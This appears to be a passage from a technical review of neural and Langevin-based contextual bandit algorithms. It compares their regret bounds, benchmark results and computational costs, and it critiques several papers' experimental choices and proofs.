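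Wang and colleagues make the same kind of assumptions as Mazumdar and colleagues. They prove that regret over T rounds is of order log T when the gaps between the arms are fixed, and at most of order √(KT log T) for K arms regardless of the gaps. Their original proof required about T/n updates after an arm's nth reward, or about 10,000 after the first reward in a 10,000-round run. A revised proof requires only one update per reward.

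The simulations of TS-SA had 10 or 50 arms, 10,000 rounds, and rewards drawn from Gaussians or mixtures of two Gaussians. With one update per reward, TS-SA had less regret than UCB, ordinary Thompson sampling and a one-step version of the algorithm of Mazumdar and colleagues. Unlike the version in the theorem, the tested version averaged the gradient over a window of recent rewards and began by playing every arm several times.

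Wang and colleagues recommend at least 20 trials per arm for this warm-up. With 50 arms, 20 trials each take up 1,000 of the 10,000 rounds and, if the gap is 0.5, cause a regret of 490.

The warm-up may also explain much of the algorithm's success. In the default settings for the sensitivity tests, with ten arms and 19 warm-up trials per arm, h·wₙ is about 0.11/n, while a plain average would use 1/n. If the rewards have variance 1, an arm's estimate after 500 trials still puts about 69% of its weight on its value at the end of the warm-up.

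TS-SA also needs more tuning than you might expect from its fixed step size. It has eight settings, and Wang and colleagues searched 2,000 combinations, running each 50 times. The step size mattered little in that search but a lot when they varied it alone. They also found that a small window with noisy rewards, or a badly chosen temperature, can cause linear regret. They leave contextual bandits to future work, and none of their experiments used a neural network.

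### Refreshing the draws less often

Another way to reduce the number of steps is to sample in batches, as *BFTS* (2026) does for a contextual bandit whose reward model is a sum of decision trees. This model's posterior also has no simple formula, so the algorithm generates a pool of approximate samples at scheduled times and picks one at random in each round until the next refresh. *BFTS* cites a theorem by Kalkanli and Ozgur that Thompson sampling can keep near-optimal regret with a number of updates that grows only logarithmically, but the theorem doesn't establish that a pool of approximate samples is accurate enough.

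The same schedule could help LMC-TS. If it saved 20 networks, 100 steps apart, and used them for the next 100 rounds, it would take 2,000 steps instead of 10,000. At four bytes per weight, 20 copies of a network with three million weights take up 240 megabytes. But the saved networks don't learn from new rewards. If one of them greatly overestimates a bad arm, the algorithm will use that network about five times before the next refresh, even if the first trial exposes the mistake.

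## The 2025 benchmark of Langevin samplers against NeuralUCB and epsilon-greedy

Anand and Liaw compared LMC-TS and 15 related samplers with LinUCB, LinTS, NeuralUCB and ε-greedy. Many of the samplers use feel-good Thompson sampling, a variant that favours optimistic reward models. LMC-TS again did well on a linear problem, but ε-greedy had the lowest average regret on three of the six neural problems, LMC-TS on two and NeuralUCB on one.

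### A bonus for optimistic models

Ordinary Thompson sampling can get trapped, as LinTS does in Hamidi and Bayati's examples. Tong Zhang proposed feel-good Thompson sampling to fix this. It draws a reward model f from

p(f) ∝ p₀(f) · exp(−η Σₛ (f(xₛ) − rₛ)² + λ Σₛ min(b, Mₛ(f))).

Here p₀ is the prior, η is the weight on squared error, and Mₛ(f) is the highest reward that f predicts for any arm available in round s. The last term is the bonus, whose size depends on λ, and the cap b limits how much a single round can add.

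Suppose one arm has a known mean reward of 0.5. The second arm's mean is 0.2 under model A and 0.8 under model B. B is true, but its prior probability is one in 1,000. Ordinary Thompson sampling would typically take about 700 rounds to try the second arm. With the bonus, the odds of B grow every round because its highest predicted mean is 0.3 above A's. If λ = 0.1, they grow by a factor of e^0.03 per round, and the algorithm typically tries the second arm within about 100 rounds.

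The bonus also increases regret when A is true. With η = 1, each play of the second arm lowers the log odds of B by 0.36 on average, while the bonus raises them by 0.03 every round. The two effects balance when the algorithm plays the second arm once every 12 rounds, which adds an average of 0.025 to the regret per round for as long as it runs. A fixed λ therefore leads to linear regret in this example, so λ has to be smaller for longer runs.

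### Why the bonus removes the extra √d

The regret in a round is the sum of two parts:

- the sampled model's prediction for the chosen arm, minus that arm's true mean reward
- the true mean reward of the best arm, minus the sampled model's prediction for the chosen arm.

The first part is large when the model overestimates the chosen arm, and the resulting data correct that error. The second is large when the model underestimates the best available reward. LinTS proofs control this second part by widening the posterior in every direction, which causes the extra √d in the regret bound. The feel-good bonus instead directly lowers the probability of models that predict a low best reward.

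For K arms and d parameters, the resulting bound is roughly λKT + d·log(dT)/λ, up to constants. Choosing λ to balance the two terms gives regret of order √(dKT), up to logarithmic factors. *Tight Regret and Complexity Bounds for Thompson Sampling via Langevin Monte Carlo*, by Huix, Zhang and Durmus, assumes at most d arms, so its bound for linear models is of order d√T.

With so few arms, the LinTS bound is also of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, so the improvement is small. Li and Gu (2025), in *Variance-Aware Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, prove a bound of the same order without limiting the number of arms.

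### Smoothing and Metropolis correction

The bonus makes the posterior non-Gaussian even for a linear model, so the algorithm can no longer draw from it exactly. Huix and colleagues use Langevin sampling instead. They first smooth the bonus, because its gradient jumps where a prediction reaches the cap. Their version replaces min(b, M) with

b − log(1 + exp(s(b − M)))/s,

where a larger s gives a sharper bend. With b = 1 and s = 10, a prediction of exactly 1 earns 0.93 instead of 1.

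The maximum over arms also has kinks, which this smoothing doesn't remove. Where two arms tie for the highest prediction, the bonus bends the loss downwards, so the posterior can have a separate peak for each arm. The theorem assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere, which seems to exclude such ties.

Plain Langevin sampling also has the discretisation bias described earlier. A Metropolis correction removes it by treating each step from θ to θ′ as a proposal, which the algorithm accepts with probability

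min(1, π(θ′)q(θ′ → θ) / (π(θ)q(θ → θ′))).

Here π is the target density and q is the probability density of proposing that move. If the algorithm rejects the proposal, it stays at θ. The corrected sampler is called MALA. Anand and Liaw print the acceptance rule without the q terms. If their code also omits them, its samples will be spread too narrowly.

MALA's Metropolis correction greatly reduces the sampling that the theorem requires. Huix and colleagues count evaluations of the reward model or its gradient on one past observation. Leaving out logarithms and the condition number κ, their bound is of order dT⁴ for plain Langevin sampling and dT² for MALA. With 20 parameters and 1,000 rounds, dT⁴ is 20 trillion and dT² is 20 million. The bounds differ this much because the theorem allows a sampling error of only 1/T in each round. As the permitted error shrinks, the number of steps grows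 with its inverse square for plain Langevin sampling but only logarithmically for MALA.

LMC-TS needs about κT² evaluations, so MALA with the bonus needs about d times as many. This count leaves out the work of finding the best arm in each past round. The bonus depends on that arm's predicted reward, so each pass through the data requires predictions for all K arms, not just the one the algorithm played.

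### How the benchmark works

The main linear problem has five arms, 20 parameters and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Anand and Liaw also tested a 40-parameter version and a logistic problem with 50 arms. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and they averaged the results over ten random seeds.

Besides LMC-TS and MALA, the benchmark included Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the parameters a velocity and takes several steps before accepting or rejecting the result. Variants of these samplers added the feel-good bonus, preconditioning (which rescales the steps using the matrix V), or both. Another version estimated gradients from small batches of data.

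The neural problems used six classification datasets with five seeds each. Runs lasted 10,000 rounds, or 15,000 for Covertype, with 100 gradient steps per round. For each algorithm, Anand and Liaw chose the better of a two-layer network with 100 units per layer and a four-layer network with 50. They tuned the other settings once per dataset on what they call a modest grid.

The researchers judged that MALA and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo require too much computation for neural networks, so the neural samplers all use plain Langevin steps. Their version of NeuralUCB measures uncertainty only from the activations of the last hidden layer. Its matrix therefore has at most 100 rows and columns, so the algorithm can use the full matrix instead of a diagonal approximation.

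### Linear results

The table gives the final regret and its standard deviation across runs.

| Algorithm | Linear, 20 parameters | Linear, 40 parameters | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 73.0 ± 13.8 | 126.3 ± 19.3 | 176.9 ± 41.9 |
| LinTS | 114.7 ± 8.8 | 204.6 ± 19.1 | 179.9 ± 53.2 |
| LMC-TS | 62.6 ± 9.5 | 129.1 ± 16.1 | 202.7 ± 44.1 |
| MALA | 61.3 ± 26.6 | 100.6 ± 10.0 | 194.0 ± 76.9 |
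| LMC-TS with bonus, λ = 0.5 | 213.0 ± 126.0 | 163.6 ± 22.4 | 184.8 ± 38.0 |

As in its original tests, LMC-TS had much less regret than LinTS on the linear problems, probably because it explored less. LinUCB used a bonus of only 0.1·s(x), where s(x) is the arm's uncertainty. At this noise level, the exact posterior's standard deviation is about 0.5·s(x), while the stated LinTS setting implies at least 0.7·s(x). When Anand and Liaw lowered the inverse temperature β of LMC-TS from 1,000 to 1, which adds noise, its regret on the 20-parameter problem rose from 62.6 to 94.0.

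Huix and colleagues also found that a multiplier of 0.1 was best for LinUCB on a similar problem with 1,000 rounds. With that setting, LinUCB beat every sampler except MALA with the smoothed bonus. These experiments give little reason to prefer a random draw over a well-tuned deterministic bonus on a linear problem.

A few of the other linear results probably come from poor settings or implementation:

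- ε-greedy had a regret of 19,879 with 20 parameters. It made only about 100 random choices, so nearly all the loss must have come from its greedy choices. A reward estimate that ignores the context could explain this.
- The small-batch version of LMC-TS had a regret of 73.2 with 20 parameters and 19,237 with 40.
- Underdamped Langevin sampling did worse than the ordinary version. It used a friction of 0.1, compared with 2 in the work of Zheng and colleagues. With a step size of 0.01, for example, 100 steps would leave about 90% of the starting velocity.

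### How large the bonus should be

Anand and Liaw also varied the bonus on the 20-parameter problem. These are the average regrets for LMC-TS:

| Version | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel-good | 62.6 | 62.7 | 50.8 | 235.8 | 612.7 |
| Smoothed feel-good | 62.6 | 65.2 | 82.0 | 223.8 | 546.0 |

The apparent improvement from the feel-good bonus at λ = 0.1, a result of 50.8, is probably due to chance. The smoothed and unsmoothed versions both used a cap of 1,000, far above any realistic prediction on this problem. Smoothing only matters near the cap, so the two rows describe practically the same algorithm. Their average at λ = 0.1 is 66.4, slightly worse than with no bonus.

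The main comparison used λ = 0.5, which may be much too large. The linear theorem sets λ in proportion to √(log(dT)/T), which is about 0.035 here if the constant is 1. Huix and colleagues had found that the right size depends on the problem. On a logistic problem, values up to 0.01 reduced regret, while too large a bonus made it grow linearly. So Anand and Liaw provide good evidence that an oversized bonus does harm, but their main linear results provide little evidence about a well-chosen one.

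### Neural results

The columns for feel-good and smoothed feel-good refer to LMC-TS with those bonuses.

| Dataset | LMC-TS | Feel-good | Smoothed feel-good | ε-greedy | NeuralUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,457 ± 37 | 3,505 ± 2,258 | 4,506 ± 2,772 | 2,658 ± 363 | 2,444 ± 160 |
| Covertype | 7,594 ± 892 | 7,568 ± 455 | 8,006 ± 1,036 | 4,629 ± 132 | 4,798 ± 102 |
| Magic | 2,220 ± 41 | 2,198 ± 168 | 2,193 ± 34 | 2,005 ± 54 | 2,112 ± 17 |
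| Mushroom | 351 ± 54 | 435 ± 120 | 410 ± 96 | 154 ± 34 | 214 ± 127 |
| Shuttle | 210 ± 49 | 214 ± 52 | 1,503 ± 2,721 | 372 ± 426 | 2,981 ± 4,226 |
| MNIST | 1,706 ± 554 | 2,882 ± 1,495 | 1,947 ± 491 | 1,905 ± 379 | 1,719 ± 272 |

ε-greedy had the lowest average on Covertype, Magic and Mushroom, LMC-TS on Shuttle and MNIST, and NeuralUCB on Adult. Some of these wins mean little with only five runs. NeuralUCB beat LMC-TS by 12 on Adult, and LMC-TS beat NeuralUCB by 12 on MNIST, where the standard deviations were in the hundreds. The three wins of ε-greedy over LMC-TS are much larger than the random variation.

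Anand and Liaw describe these results somewhat differently in the text of the paper. They write that LMC-TS was competitive with its feel-good versions, and often better, on five of the six datasets. In the table, it beats both on four. They also write that ε-greedy had the lowest regret over the last 500 rounds on four tasks, but the table shows this on only three.

On Covertype, LMC-TS chose the wrong class in about half of all rounds. An algorithm that always chose the most common forest type, which makes up about 49% of the full dataset, would be wrong roughly as often. In the last 500 rounds, LMC-TS was wrong 46% of the time, compared with 22% for ε-greedy. On Mushroom, LMC-TS averaged one mistake in the last 500 rounds, so most of its extra regret came earlier.

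The NeuralUCB result on Shuttle reflects a few very bad runs. Two runs with a regret near 7,500 and three near zero would give almost the same average and spread as the reported result. One very bad run could also explain the smoothed feel-good result there, since four runs near 290 and one near 6,400 would match it. If the neural runs also used a cap of 1,000, the smoothing would have made no difference.

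Such a high cap could also help explain why the bonus did worse on networks. A flexible network can fit the data just as well while predicting impossibly high rewards for rarely played arms, and the bonus favours such predictions. With rewards of 0 or 1, a cap of 1 would stop the bonus from favouring predictions above 1 and still satisfy the theorem's condition on b.

### Does training noise already explore enough?

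Anand and Liaw attribute the success of ε-greedy to noise in training. Each gradient step uses a random batch of past observations, and dropout randomly switches off some hidden units. They argue that this noise already makes the network explore, so a few random choices are enough and additional optimism hurts performance.

The most direct test would be a comparison with a network that is trained in the same way but always chooses the arm with the highest predicted reward. The algorithms described in the paper don't include one.

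Batch noise is also a poor substitute for posterior uncertainty. Each arm in these problems has its own block of input features, so until the algorithm plays an arm, the input weights for that block get no gradient from the squared error, whichever batch it draws. Langevin noise still moves those weights. Dropout could randomise the predictions for untried arms, but only if it stays on when the algorithm chooses an arm.

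LMC-TS also trains on random batches, so it has this noise as well as the Langevin noise. If Anand and Liaw are right, LMC-TS should do better with less Langevin noise. The linear results and the early losses on Mushroom fit this idea. The Covertype results are harder to interpret, because a network can make mistakes from too much noise or too little training.

A simpler explanation is that most of these datasets need little deliberate exploration, because they have few arms and contexts varied enough for even a greedy algorithm to collect useful data. This explanation doesn't require training noise, but the published results are consistent with both. Shuttle is a partial exception, since the regret of ε-greedy varied almost nine times as much between runs there as that of LMC-TS. Posterior sampling may therefore have prevented an occasional severe failure on that dataset.

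### Why LMC-TS did better in its own paper

Anand and Liaw included all four UCI datasets on which LMC-TS had beaten the other neural algorithms in its original tests. They say they followed the same training protocol and search strategy, but LMC-TS stayed ahead only on Shuttle.

The different version of NeuralUCB probably explains part of this, since the original tests used the diagonal approximation instead of a full matrix for the last layer.

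LMC-TS itself did badly on Covertype, where ordinary training halved the final error rate. A stronger competitor can't explain that, and poor tuning is a more likely cause. Xu and colleagues tuned the temperature, but Anand and Liaw used a starting β of 1,000 for all the neural problems. They acknowledge that the samplers are sensitive to learning rates and batch noise. A wider search might have improved LMC-TS considerably.

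But a wide search is rarely possible with real visitors, so the 2025 results may be closer to what most users would get from LMC-TS. They also show that any neural bandit needs to be compared with ε-greedy. They don't settle how LMC-TS compares with NeuralTS, which is missing from the main neural table.

### Adjusting the bonus to the noise

Li and Gu developed a version of feel-good sampling for rewards that are noisier in some rounds than in others. It draws a model from

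p(f) ∝ p₀(f) · exp(−Σₛ (f(xₛ) − rₛ)²/σₛ² + λₜMₜ(f)),

where σₛ² measures the noise in round s, with a small minimum to avoid dividing by zero. Precise observations therefore count for more. The bonus applies only to the arms available in the current round, with λₜ = c√Λₜ/σₜ², where Λₜ is the total of the σₛ² values up to round t and c is a constant. The algorithm explores more when the next reward will be precise and so more informative.

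For linear models the regret is of order d√Λ + d, where Λ is the sum of σₛ² over all T rounds. If σₛ² is 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds, then √Λ is 10, while √T is 100. An earlier Thompson sampling algorithm had a bound of this type with an extra factor of √d.

The new bonus also removes the need to choose λ for a particular number of rounds. When σₛ² is always 1, λₜ equals c√t. In the earlier two-model example, with c = 1 and A true, the algorithm would play the second arm roughly 80 times in 10,000 rounds, compared with about 830 times under the fixed λ of 0.1. But because the bonus depends on the current context, the algorithm can't reuse a pool of saved samples as *BFTS* does.

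Li and Gu tested the algorithm only on linear problems with five features and 32 arms, using 20 Langevin steps per round. It had much lower regret than ordinary feel-good sampling and two UCB algorithms that account for the noise. That comparison used c = 0.003, although the theory suggests a value near 1. A bonus clearly above zero helped when 90% of rounds had no noise, but the best value was close to zero when every round was noisy, so the advantage in that case probably came from weighting the observations.

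The algorithm must also know the noise level before each choice. That may be realistic for a sensor with a known error, but the variance of a click depends on the click rate that the bandit is trying to learn.

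## Upper bounds on the last layer, and bonuses learned by a second network

Last-layer methods, such as the version of NeuralUCB that Anand and Liaw tested, estimate uncertainty only for the weights of the final linear layer and use the rest of the network to compute features. The covariance matrix is therefore small enough to store in full, whether the algorithm uses it for a bonus or for a random draw.

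### LinUCB on learned features

Neural-LinUCB, which Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, introduced, applies LinUCB to the outputs φ(x) of the last hidden layer. It builds a matrix A and a vector b as LinUCB builds V and b, with φ(x) in place of x. It then sets the final layer's weights to θ = A⁻¹b and plays the arm with the highest score

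φ(x)ᵀθ + α√(φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x)).

The output is linear in the final weights, so its gradient with respect to those weights is φ(x). The bonus is therefore the NeuralUCB bonus computed from only the last layer's part of the gradient.

On the earlier MNIST network, which has 100 hidden units, A takes 40 kilobytes, compared with three megabytes for just the diagonal of the NeuralUCB matrix. The network already computes φ(x) to make its prediction, so Neural-LinUCB needs no separate gradient for each arm. The bonus takes about 10,000 multiplications per arm, compared with 784,000 for φ(x).

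The algorithm updates the final-layer weights θ every round but retrains the network only every H rounds. The training loss, Σₛ(θₛᵀφ(xₛ) − rₛ)², uses the weights from round s for the observation made in that round. This probably discourages the features from changing too much, which matters because the algorithm doesn't recompute the old features in A and b. Outdated features affect the prediction as well as the bonus, whereas outdated gradients in NeuralUCB affect only the bonus.

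With the published starting weights, the algorithm would never learn anything. The two halves of the network cancel, as in NeuralUCB, but here they cancel in the features themselves, so φ(x) is zero for every arm. Then b and θ stay at zero, and so does every score. Training can't change this, because the loss doesn't depend on the network's weights when θ is zero. The experiments presumably used an ordinary random start, which the regret theorem doesn't cover.

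That theorem's bound has two terms. The first is of order d√T, as for LinUCB, where d is the number of last-layer features. The second is of order m^(−1/6)·T·E, where m is the network's width and E measures how far its predictions are from the true mean rewards. If E stays constant as T grows, a width of T³ reduces the second term to order √T. For 15,000 rounds, that is about 3.4 trillion units per layer. The bound doesn't include an effective dimension, but it is still large when the network can't learn the reward function, because E is then large.

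### What the smaller matrix saves

Xu and colleagues used networks of width 2,000 and compared running times over 15,000 rounds. NeuralUCB used only the diagonal of its matrix.

| Dataset | Arms | NeuralUCB (seconds) | Neural-LinUCB (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statlog | 7 | 19,028 | 783 | 24 |
| Magic | 2 | 18,579 | 7,263 | 2.6 |
| Covertype | 7 | 11,941 | 3,443 | 3.5 |

Neural-LinUCB took nine times as long on Magic as on Statlog, although Magic has fewer arms to score. The difference probably comes from training, which ran for up to 1,000 steps at a time but stopped early once the loss settled. These totals therefore don't show how much time the uncertainty estimate takes.

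In *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, Bui, Mallada and Liu (2025) timed the two steps separately over 100 rounds on MNIST, retraining every ten rounds. Their algorithm, Neural-σ²-LinUCB, is a version of Neural-LinUCB that gives noisy observations less weight.

| Seconds for 100 rounds | Arm selection | Network training |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralTS | 7.27 | 2.62 |
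| NeuralUCB | 6.42 | 2.28 |
| Neural-LinUCB | 0.43 | 1.86 |
| Neural-σ²-LinUCB | 0.43 | 1.86 |

NeuralTS took 13% longer than NeuralUCB to select arms. The random draws account for at most that difference, and probably much less, since NeuralTS draws only ten numbers per round. It was also 15% slower in training, where it makes no draws, so something else probably slowed the whole run.

Restricting the uncertainty estimate to the last layer made arm selection 15 times as fast. NeuralTS and NeuralUCB must have used an approximation, such as keeping only the matrix's diagonal, because the full matrix would not fit in the graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Most of the speedup therefore comes from not having to compute and process a long gradient for every arm.

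The total time fell by less, from 8.70 seconds for NeuralUCB to 2.29 for the last-layer methods, because every method still has to train a network. The saving also depends on hardware, and was around 20 seconds on an older graphics card and around 4 on a newer one.

### Weighting observations by their noise

Neural-σ²-LinUCB divides each observation's contribution to A and b by an estimate of its noise variance. For a reward between a and b with mean μ, the variance is at most

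(b − μ)(μ − a).

Rewards between 0 and 1 with mean μ have variance at most μ(1 − μ). A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the average squared reward is at most μ, and subtracting μ² gives the bound. Clicks are recorded as 0 or 1, so their variance equals this bound.

The algorithm replaces μ with its own prediction, and a minimum variance limits the weight of any one observation. If it predicts click rates of 0.5 and 0.1 for two arms, the estimated variances are 0.25 and 0.09, so an observation of the second arm counts 2.8 times as much. But if the second arm's true click rate is also 0.5, its observations get 2.8 times the weight they should, and the algorithm underestimates both the arm's click rate and the uncertainty in that estimate. Bui and colleagues found that the variance estimates were inaccurate in the first 300 rounds, when the predictions were still poor.

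When the algorithm knows a bound σₜ² on the variance in each round, the first term of its regret bound is of order

R√(dT) + d√(Σₜσₜ²),

where R is the largest possible noise. The corresponding term for Neural-LinUCB is Rd√T. With R = 1, 20 features, 10,000 rounds and a variance of 0.05, the two expressions come to about 890 and 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the variance is as large as R², there is no improvement.

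Bui and colleagues also state a bound for the practical version, in which the error from estimating the variance shrinks as 1/T². The proof of this step seems wrong, because it bounds the error by a product of two factors, each at least 1, and then treats the product as tiny. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error is |μ − μ̂|·|1 − μ − μ̂|, where μ̂ is the predicted mean. For the underestimated arm above, that is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is larger than the variance estimate.

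In an experiment on a synthetic problem with 20 features, four arms and 10,000 rounds, Neural-σ²-LinUCB had a regret below 1,000, about 600 less than Neural-LinUCB and 1,200 less than NeuralUCB. The published total rewards for the same problem suggest smaller gains of about 400 and 670. The algorithm also had the lowest regret on Shuttle, MNIST, Covertype and CIFAR-10.

Knowledge of the noise can't explain most of these gains. In the synthetic problem, each round's noise variance was a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the arm's mean reward, so no formula based on the mean could identify the noisy rounds. The classification rewards had no noise.

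A simpler explanation is that the weighting reduces exploration. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the estimated variance is at most 0.25, so each observation adds at least four times as much to A as it does in Neural-LinUCB. With plenty of data, this cuts the bonus by roughly half or more. Bui and colleagues used the same multiplier, α = 0.02, for both algorithms, so tuning Neural-LinUCB separately might have closed part of the gap. But a version that knew the true variances did even better on the synthetic problem, so accurate weights probably do help.

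Bui and colleagues attribute the lower regret to better calibration, meaning that a 90% interval should contain the reward about 90% of the time. Their results on the same synthetic problem don't fit this well:

| Algorithm | Total reward | Calibration error | Typical standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 7,459 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| NeuralUCB | 10,658 | 0.26 | 1.07 |
| Neural-LinUCB | 10,929 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
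| Neural-σ²-LinUCB | 11,327 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

Neural-LinUCB had the worst calibration but earned more reward than NeuralUCB. The calibration test counts how often an interval contains the noisy reward, and the noise had a typical standard deviation of 0.71. Exploration depends on uncertainty about the mean reward. That uncertainty should shrink towards zero as data accumulate, so an algorithm that knew the means perfectly would fail the test.

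### Sampling from the last layer

The same small matrix also makes Thompson sampling fast. NeuralLinear, which Riquelme and colleagues tested in 2018, fits a Bayesian linear regression for each arm on the last-layer features. In each round, it draws a noise variance and a weight vector for every arm and plays the arm with the highest predicted reward under those weights. Unlike Neural-LinUCB, it recomputes the features of all past observations whenever it retrains the network, so its matrix always matches the current features.

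With 100 features, factorising a matrix to draw a weight vector takes a few hundred thousand operations, which is more than evaluating one bonus but little compared with training. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Neural-LinUCB had lower regret than NeuralLinear on all three datasets. But they used only one exploration setting, 0.02, so this is weak evidence against sampling.

Riquelme and colleagues compared NeuralLinear with many other approximate posteriors, using networks with two layers of 100 units and averaging over 50 runs. The table shows a selection of their results, with settings they guessed in advance. Regret is a percentage of the regret from choosing at random.

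| Method | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralLinear | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 |
| Linear model, exact posterior | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 61.9 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 73.4 |
| Dropout | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 17.6 | 66.2 |
| Variational inference | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 71.4 |
| Noise from constant-step training | 26.4 | 6.8 | 22.5 | 88.2 | 70.1 |
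| Greedy network | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 |

Variational inference fits a simple distribution, here an independent Gaussian for each weight, to the posterior. It did much worse than the greedy network on three of the five datasets. Training noise gave the lowest regret on Covertype but was nearly as bad as random choice on Financial. Riquelme and colleagues explain that such methods learn the features and the uncertainty together, and a bandit has to act before either has converged. NeuralLinear computes an exact posterior for its current features after every observation, even if the features are still poor.

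The linear model with an exact posterior ranked better on average across the benchmark than NeuralLinear. On Financial and Jester, accurate uncertainty on a simple model evidently helped more than a flexible model did.

Phan and colleagues gave examples showing that an approximation can stay close to the true posterior while regret keeps growing. One cause, which Riquelme and colleagues had already pointed out, is that the approximation affects which data the algorithm collects. If it leads the algorithm to play one bad arm repeatedly, the approximate and true posteriors can agree about that arm while both stay close to the prior for the others.

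Riquelme and colleagues compare two diagonal approximations of a linear posterior with the exact posterior. One keeps only the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix, as the diagonal versions of NeuralTS and NeuralUCB do, and it had even lower regret than the exact posterior. The other keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, and its regret became very high when the number of features rose from 15 to 30.

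In the earlier example with two weights and nine trials of an arm with features (1, 1), the arm's exact standard deviation is 0.32. The first approximation gives 0.45 and the second gives 1.03, so with the second, the algorithm keeps exploring an arm whose reward it has already estimated well.

### What the last layer leaves out

The main objection to last-layer methods is that they treat the features as known. If the hidden layers haven't learned to distinguish two contexts, the last layer assigns both the same uncertainty.

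Suppose a network has inputs x₁ and x₂ and one hidden unit, h = max(0, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂), and its output is 0.8h. The contexts (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give h = 0.5. After nine trials of the first context with λ = 1, a last-layer method gives both contexts a standard deviation of 0.28, although it has never tried the second. The full gradient features are (0.8, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.8, 0.5), which give standard deviations of 0.31 and 0.91. The second is larger because the trials provide almost no information about the weight on x₂.

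Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, try to restore the missing uncertainty without a large matrix. Their method, Rich-BLL, works as follows:

1. It computes the gradient features of past observations and separates the last-layer part φ from the earlier part g.
2. It finds the matrix M for which Mφ best predicts g, by least squares.
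3. It replaces the prior covariance I of the last-layer weights with I + MᵀM.

With noise variance σ², the variance of an arm's mean reward becomes

φᵀ(Σₛφₛφₛᵀ/σ² + (I + MᵀM)⁻¹)⁻¹φ.

This still needs only a small matrix, and the variance is never lower than that of an ordinary Bayesian last layer. The method can save more time by using a random subset of past observations. The resulting error shrinks as one over the square root of the subset's size.

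But the variance still depends on the context only through φ. In the example, M = (1.6, 0) and I + MᵀM is 3.56, so both contexts get a standard deviation of 0.31. That is correct for the context the algorithm has tried and far too low for the other. Rich-BLL increases the uncertainty along directions the features already represent, but it can't assign different uncertainties to contexts with the same features.

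Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested it with Thompson sampling on the Wheel bandit, which Riquelme and colleagues designed to require exploration. Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1. One arm always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0, except that when the point is farther than δ from the center, the arm assigned to its quadrant gives about 50. When δ = 0.99, the large reward is available in only 2% of contexts, so an algorithm can easily settle on the arm that gives 1.2.

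The next table again gives regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random. It includes variational Bayesian last layers, a 2024 method by Harrison, Willes and Snoek that trains the network together with a distribution over the weights of its last layer. The results for that method and for NeuralLinear come from their paper.

| Method | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
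| Ordinary Bayesian last layer | 1.20 | 5.30 | 12.10 | 55.80 |
| NeuralLinear | 1.10 | 4.32 | 11.42 | 52.64 |
| Rich-BLL | 0.48 | 2.60 | 4.70 | 21.80 |
| Rich-BLL with a subset of the data | 0.50 | 2.63 | 4.76 | 22.30 |
| Variational Bayesian last layer | 0.46 | 2.54 | 4.82 | 24.44 |

Rich-BLL had less than half the regret of the ordinary last layer, and using a subset of the data made almost no difference. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues conclude that uncertainty from the earlier layers improves exploration. But the variational method did about as well, even though it too measures uncertainty only in the last layer. The ordinary last layer may instead have done worse because its prior was too narrow, which would be easy to test with a wider one.

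### Learning the bonus

NeuralUCB and the last-layer methods all calculate uncertainty from a formula. Ban, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Exploitation and Exploration of Contextual Bandits*, replace the formula with a second neural network. Their algorithm, EE-Net, plays the arm with the highest value of

f₁(x) + f₂(∇f₁(x)).

The first network, f₁, predicts the arm's reward. The second, f₂, takes f₁'s gradient features as input and predicts the "potential gain", which is the actual reward minus f₁'s prediction. If f₁ predicts 0.60 and the reward is 0, the target for f₂ is −0.60. After each round, both networks take a training step on the new observation.

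The idea comes from the NeuralUCB bonus, which is also a function of the gradient features. EE-Net learns that function from data, and the weights of f₂ replace the matrix U as the record of past gradients. Memory use therefore grows only linearly with the number of weights, as it does with a diagonal matrix, but EE-Net still needs a gradient for every arm. In the experiments, Ban and colleagues compressed each gradient to ten numbers before passing it to f₂.

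Unusually, EE-Net's adjustment to an arm's score can be negative. NeuralUCB always raises the score, and NeuralTS raises or lowers it at random. Ban and colleagues argue that an algorithm should raise the scores of arms it has underestimated and lower those of arms it has overestimated. This is sensible if f₂ can distinguish the two cases, but then f₂ is mainly correcting the first network's predictions.

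EE-Net has no term that guarantees more exploration of arms with little data. Both networks learn only from the arms the algorithm plays, so a decoy of the kind Slivkins and colleagues describe could mislead both. If f₁ correctly predicts the reward of the arm it ranks best, the errors on that arm average zero, and f₂ gets no training signal that favors another arm.

Ban and colleagues also suggest training f₂ on the absolute size of the error, which would always give a positive bonus. But that bonus would include noise in the rewards as well as uncertainty about their average. For an arm with a known click rate of 0.5, every error has size 0.5, so the bonus would stay at 0.5 however often the algorithm played the arm.

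Deb and colleagues point out that the analysis of an earlier version of EE-Net, from 2022, assumed independent contexts from a fixed distribution, and that the algorithm stored every past network and picked one at random for each prediction. Storing 10,000 copies of the MNIST network would take about 31 gigabytes. The later version keeps only the current pair of networks.

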